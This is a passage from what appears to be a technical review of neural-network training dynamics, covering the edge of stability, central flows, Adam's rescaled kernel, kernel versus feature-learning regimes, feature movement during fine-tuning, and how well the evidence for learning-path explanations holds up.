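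Real networks usually avoid this runaway growth because of the loss's third derivatives. When the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction, the gradient gains a component that reduces the sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this effect to describe the average path of the parameters without the oscillations. With one unstable direction, it is

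$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\Big[\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac12 \sigma^2\, \nabla S(\theta)\Big]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the oscillation. Below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. At the threshold, $\sigma^2$ takes the value that stops $S$ from rising further.

This is the best available answer to the problem of large steps. The networks' predictions under this "central flow" generally matched those of real training on six architectures, including a ResNet and two kinds of transformer. Gradient descent with very small steps gave different predictions. The match also gives some support to Ren's smoothed learning paths, because an average path can be predictable even when the raw one is erratic. However, the added term also changes the network's predictions, and we can't attribute that change to any one example's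 label because it comes from the curvature of the whole training loss.

The tests used full batches, small networks and small datasets, because calculating the flow takes a lot of compute. The flow was less accurate at large learning rates and often with ReLU. Cohen and colleagues expect the flow to hold at larger scales, since researchers have observed the edge of stability at those scales too.

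We also can't tell how much of the noise in Ren's CIFAR-10 paths came from instability, because the image classifiers trained on small random batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that stability then depends on how curvature varies between batches, and that the loss can oscillate for reasons other than instability. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that the quantity that settles near $2/\eta$ is batch sharpness, the curvature along each batch's own gradient. Its evidence does not separate batch sharpness well from ordinary sharpness. With batches of 100 and a threshold of 200, batch sharpness was about 183 and ordinary sharpness was about 200.

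### Momentum and Adam

With momentum, each step also includes a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one. The decomposition can accommodate this as a sum over past steps $s$:

$$\Delta q^t(x_o) \approx \eta \sum_{s \le t} \beta^{\,t-s}\, A^t(x_o)\, K^{t,s}(x_o, x_s)\, G^s$$

Here $x_s$ is the example used at step $s$, and $K^{t,s}$ compares the gradients of $x_o$ at step $t$ with those of $x_s$ at step $s$. With $\beta = 0.9$, an example keeps 35% of its original weight after ten steps, and its total effect is about ten times that of a single plain step. A turn in a learning path may therefore lag behind the change in forces that caused it.

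Adam also divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these sizes, the relevant similarity is no longer $K$ but

$$K_P(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\, P^{-1}\, \big(\nabla_\theta z(x_u)\big)^\top$$

Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which can reverse the ranking of influences. Suppose a logit depends on two parameters, with sensitivities of $(1, 0.1)$ for the updating example, $(0.1, 0)$ for one observing example and $(0, 0.1)$ for another. The updating example's ordinary similarities to the two observing examples are 0.1 and 0.01. If the two parameters' gradients typically have sizes 1 and 0.01, the similarities under Adam are 0.1 and 1. Ren's account of how influences build up requires a fairly stable ranking, but under Adam the ranking depends on the recent gradients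 of the whole training set.

Adam has its own edge of stability. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that with eight adaptive optimizers, the sharpness rescaled by $P$ settled near $38/\eta$. This is the value of

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

for Adam's usual momentum setting, $\beta_1 = 0.9$. As *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains, the ordinary sharpness can keep rising meanwhile.

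We can't assume that a result for plain gradient descent also holds for Adam. Networks trained with Adam still learned true labels before false ones in the information-budget experiments, but in Toy256, Adam reversed the relation between simplicity and learning speed for a small ResNet. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that little work explains how Adam's rescaling moves its sharpness relative to the stability threshold.

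### When the network learns what counts as similar

$K$ can change even with small steps. Theorists distinguish a kernel regime, in which $K$ stays nearly constant, from a feature-learning regime, in which the network's internal representations change and $K$ changes with them. The same network can be in either regime, depending on the scale of its output.

The model $f(x) = \alpha\, a\, w\, x$ has two parameters, $a$ and $w$, which both start at 1. For the input $x = 1$, its $K$ is $\alpha^2(a^2 + w^2)$. If $\alpha = 30$, training can raise the output by 1 with tiny changes to $a$ and $w$, and $K$ grows by only 3%. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the parameters have to grow a lot to raise the output by the same amount, and $K$ becomes 11 times as large. Simon and colleagues show the same contrast in a network with 200 hidden units that learned to copy a smaller one. With $\alpha = 30$, the hidden weights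 barely moved although the loss fell. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they grew and lined up with the smaller network's weights.

In the two-parameter model, $K$ changes only in size. With more input features, its pattern can change too. Let the input be colour and shape, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $f(x) = a\,(w \cdot x)$. Then

$$K(x, x') = a^2\,(x \cdot x') + (w \cdot x)(w \cdot x')$$

A red circle, $(1, 1)$, has a dot product of zero with both a red triangle, $(1, -1)$, and a blue circle, $(-1, 1)$. If $w$ starts close to zero, training on the red circle hardly changes the model's output for either. Once the model has learned to report colour, with $a = 1$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the red circle's similarity is $+1$ to the red triangle and $-1$ to the blue circle, so training on it pushes their outputs in opposite directions.

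Ren's check on the stability of $K$ between digits used only its norm, which would miss this difference because both influences have size 1.

In measurements of practical networks, $K$ changes fastest at the start, but the results differ on when it settles. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) found that the norm of $K$ rose steeply, mostly because the whole kernel grew, while its correlation with the initial kernel changed much less. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) found that the kernel changed rapidly for a short time, then slowly but steadily. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that a vision transformer's kernel stabilized within 50 to 200 epochs of an 800-epoch run, but only for ten training points.

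Part of the disagreement is about the scale of the time axis. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) measured how well the kernel at each checkpoint performs and found that it kept improving through most of training when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the interval from epoch 10 to 100 is as long as the interval from epoch 1 to 10. None of these measurements tests whether a mislabelled image keeps the same neighbours, which is the kind of stability the zig-zag explanation depends on.

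The learning rate also affects the direction in which $K$ changes. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured the alignment between $K$ and the targets $y$:

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\lVert y \rVert^2\, \lVert K \rVert_F}$$

Suppose there are two training examples with targets $+1$ and $-1$. The kernels

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

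have the same norm, but their alignments are 1 and 0. With the first, training on either example helps with both. With the second, the two examples' pushes cancel exactly and the model learns nothing.

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on roughly 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, from the same starting point to about the same loss. Larger learning rates produced kernels that were better aligned with the targets. Alignment rose fastest when sharpness was falling at the edge of stability. In one run, it rose by 0.029 over six steps of falling sharpness, then fell by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as sharpness rose. Large steps therefore change which images the network treats as similar, rather than just adding noise around the path that small steps would follow.

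One reply is that $K$ may change little when researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model. Simon and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that language-model fine-tuning is close to the kernel regime. That would suit Ren and Sutherland's analysis, although one of the two papers is their own. Ren is uncertain how useful his analysis is in the feature-learning regime.

### Following features as they move

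In 2023, Ren and colleagues tried to track the features themselves. They gave a pretrained network a new output layer and trained it on a new task in two stages, first the output layer alone and then the whole network. Kumar and colleagues had recommended training the output layer to convergence first, because training the whole network with a random output layer can distort good features. But if the new task differs from the old one, the features may need to change.

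Let $h$ be the network's internal features and $W$ the weights of the output layer. Over $N$ training examples, a step changes the features by about

$$\Delta h(x_o) \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_u K(x_o, x_u)\, W^\top \big(e_{y_u} - q(x_u)\big)$$

where $K$ now covers only the layers that produce $h$. The gap limits how far the features can move, and Ren calls its average size at the start of the second stage the energy. The output layer sets the direction. Without the first stage, the energy is high, but $W$ starts out random and changes quickly, so the pushes on the features are inconsistent. After a very long first stage, $W$ is stable but little energy remains.

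Stopping in between often worked better than either extreme. For a ResNet18 moved from ImageNet to STL10, another set of photographs, stopping when the output layer reached about 85% accuracy worked well. Training to convergence was also not the best choice in most of the other tests, which included molecules and image segmentation.

To change the energy separately, they used label smoothing. If the first stage trains on softened labels and the second on one-hot labels, a gap remains even after the first stage converges. These are the results for a ResNet50 on STL10:

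| Stage with smoothed labels | Squared movement of features | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.7 | 97.58% |
| First only | 9.3 | 97.92% |
| Both | 7.4 | 97.69% |
| Second only | 13.9 | 97.04% |

Smoothing only the second stage moved the features most and gave the worst accuracy, because the remaining gap then pushes the features the opposite way. The accuracy differences are small, but the changes in how far the features moved fit the explanation.

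The theory behind this work doesn't fully describe how features move. To calculate how their length and direction change, Ren and colleagues used a simplified linear network and approximated $K$ by its starting value. The theory also can't predict how much movement a task needs, so they recommend trying several durations for the first stage and choosing the one with the best validation accuracy.

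### Confidence, attention and circuits

The decomposition tracks probabilities, and a higher probability for a correct answer doesn't always mean a better model. Suppose the answer to a question can be phrased correctly in many ways. Fine-tuning might raise the probability of the phrasing in the training set from 1% to 10% while the total for all correct phrasings falls from 60% to 50%, so the model is wrong more often. Loss on test images is a good guide to an ordinary classifier's performance, but Ren acknowledges that this link is much weaker for language models, and that greater confidence in some correct responses need not improve reasoning or generalization. Researchers can reduce the problem by also measuring accuracy at the checkpoints where they record the learning path.

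Ren also lists the simplified treatment of transformers as a limitation. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens, does affect $K$, because the gradients pass through it. But $K$ adds up the effects of all the parameters. We could split the sum by component:

$$K(x_o, x_u) = \sum_c \nabla_{\theta_c} z(x_o)\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_c} z(x_u)\big)^\top$$

where $\theta_c$ are the parameters of one attention head or layer. A large term would show that training passes influence through that component. It wouldn't show what the component computes, for which researchers would still need to trace the circuit and intervene on it. Ren proposes combining the two kinds of analysis in future work.

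### Concepts that don't fit on separate axes

Another weakness is that the studies of image generators mostly use synthetic data. They do this because a concept space needs a known list of factors that can vary independently, and many real concepts don't form such a list.

Some concepts are hierarchical. Wing colour applies to a canary but not to a salmon, so we can't place every animal on a wing-colour axis. Other concepts are relations between objects. "A red cube left of a blue sphere" and "a blue cube left of a red sphere" contain the same colours, shapes and relation. If the axes represent only which colours, shapes and relations are present, the two images occupy the same point.

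Separate axes for each object's colour would distinguish them, but the relations still wouldn't vary independently. Three objects in a row form three pairs, and each pair has two orders, so independent relations would give eight combinations. Only six can occur, because if A is left of B and B is left of C, A must be left of C. A model's inability to draw the other two is therefore not a failure to generalize.

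Theorists can study hierarchical data when they know its rules, as Favero and colleagues did with their grammar. For photographs, researchers still have to choose which factors to measure, and an unmeasured factor that varies with one of them can change the learning path without appearing in the plot.

### Describing, predicting and intervening

Drawing a learning path after training describes it. A stronger explanation predicts the path in advance, and an intervention can show what caused it.

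For the cat labelled "dog", nine neighbours, each with similarity 0.3, pull the prediction towards "cat" with a combined strength of 2.7 times their average gap. If the image's own gap is 0.9, the path should turn when the neighbours' average gap falls to about 0.33. We could check this by recording their gap at the turn. To test whether the neighbours cause the turn, we could remove three of them and see whether the path turns sooner.

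The main results differ in how far they go:

| Result | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' equation for the path of the small blue circles | Description | The equation already contains the detour |
| Rephrased answers becoming more likely, then less likely, in fine-tuning | Description | The proposed forces fit the observed order of the falls |
| Guo and colleagues' forecasts of forgotten examples | Prediction | They caught about 70% of cases, with many false alarms |
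| Marty and colleagues' switches between colour, shape and watermark | Prediction | Separate training runs supplied the estimates |
| Colour contrast and the order of learning | Intervention | Changing the contrast changed which concept came first |
| The squeezing effect in preference training | Intervention | Making rejected answers likelier first weakened it |
| The one-hot label as the cause of the turn in zig-zag paths | Intervention | Training on true distributions removed the turn in synthetic data |

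An intervention can establish a cause without giving a numerical prediction. Increasing the colour contrast makes a model learn colour sooner, but we can't use the definition of concept signal to calculate how many training steps this will take.

Research on the edge of stability has combined the two most clearly. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network until its sharpness settled at 200, then cut the learning rate so that the threshold became 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues went further in their central-flow experiments, predicting whole training trajectories from the same starting parameters. They also removed the sharpness term from their equation for RMSProp, an optimizer similar to Adam without momentum. Without that term, the equation's trajectory went into sharper regions and learning was slower.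 However, this intervention changed the equation, not the optimizer itself.

The more recent *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* extends this approach to Adam and compares its equations with real training runs of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The runs used momentum settings between 0.4 and 0.8, below the usual 0.9.

These architectures are realistic, but the predictions cover the loss, the parameters and the sharpness, not when a mislabelled image's path will turn towards its false label or when a generator will first draw an unseen combination. A comparable test of Ren's explanation would calculate the competing pulls on many mislabelled images early in training, predict the epoch at which each path will turn, and then continue training to check the predictions.
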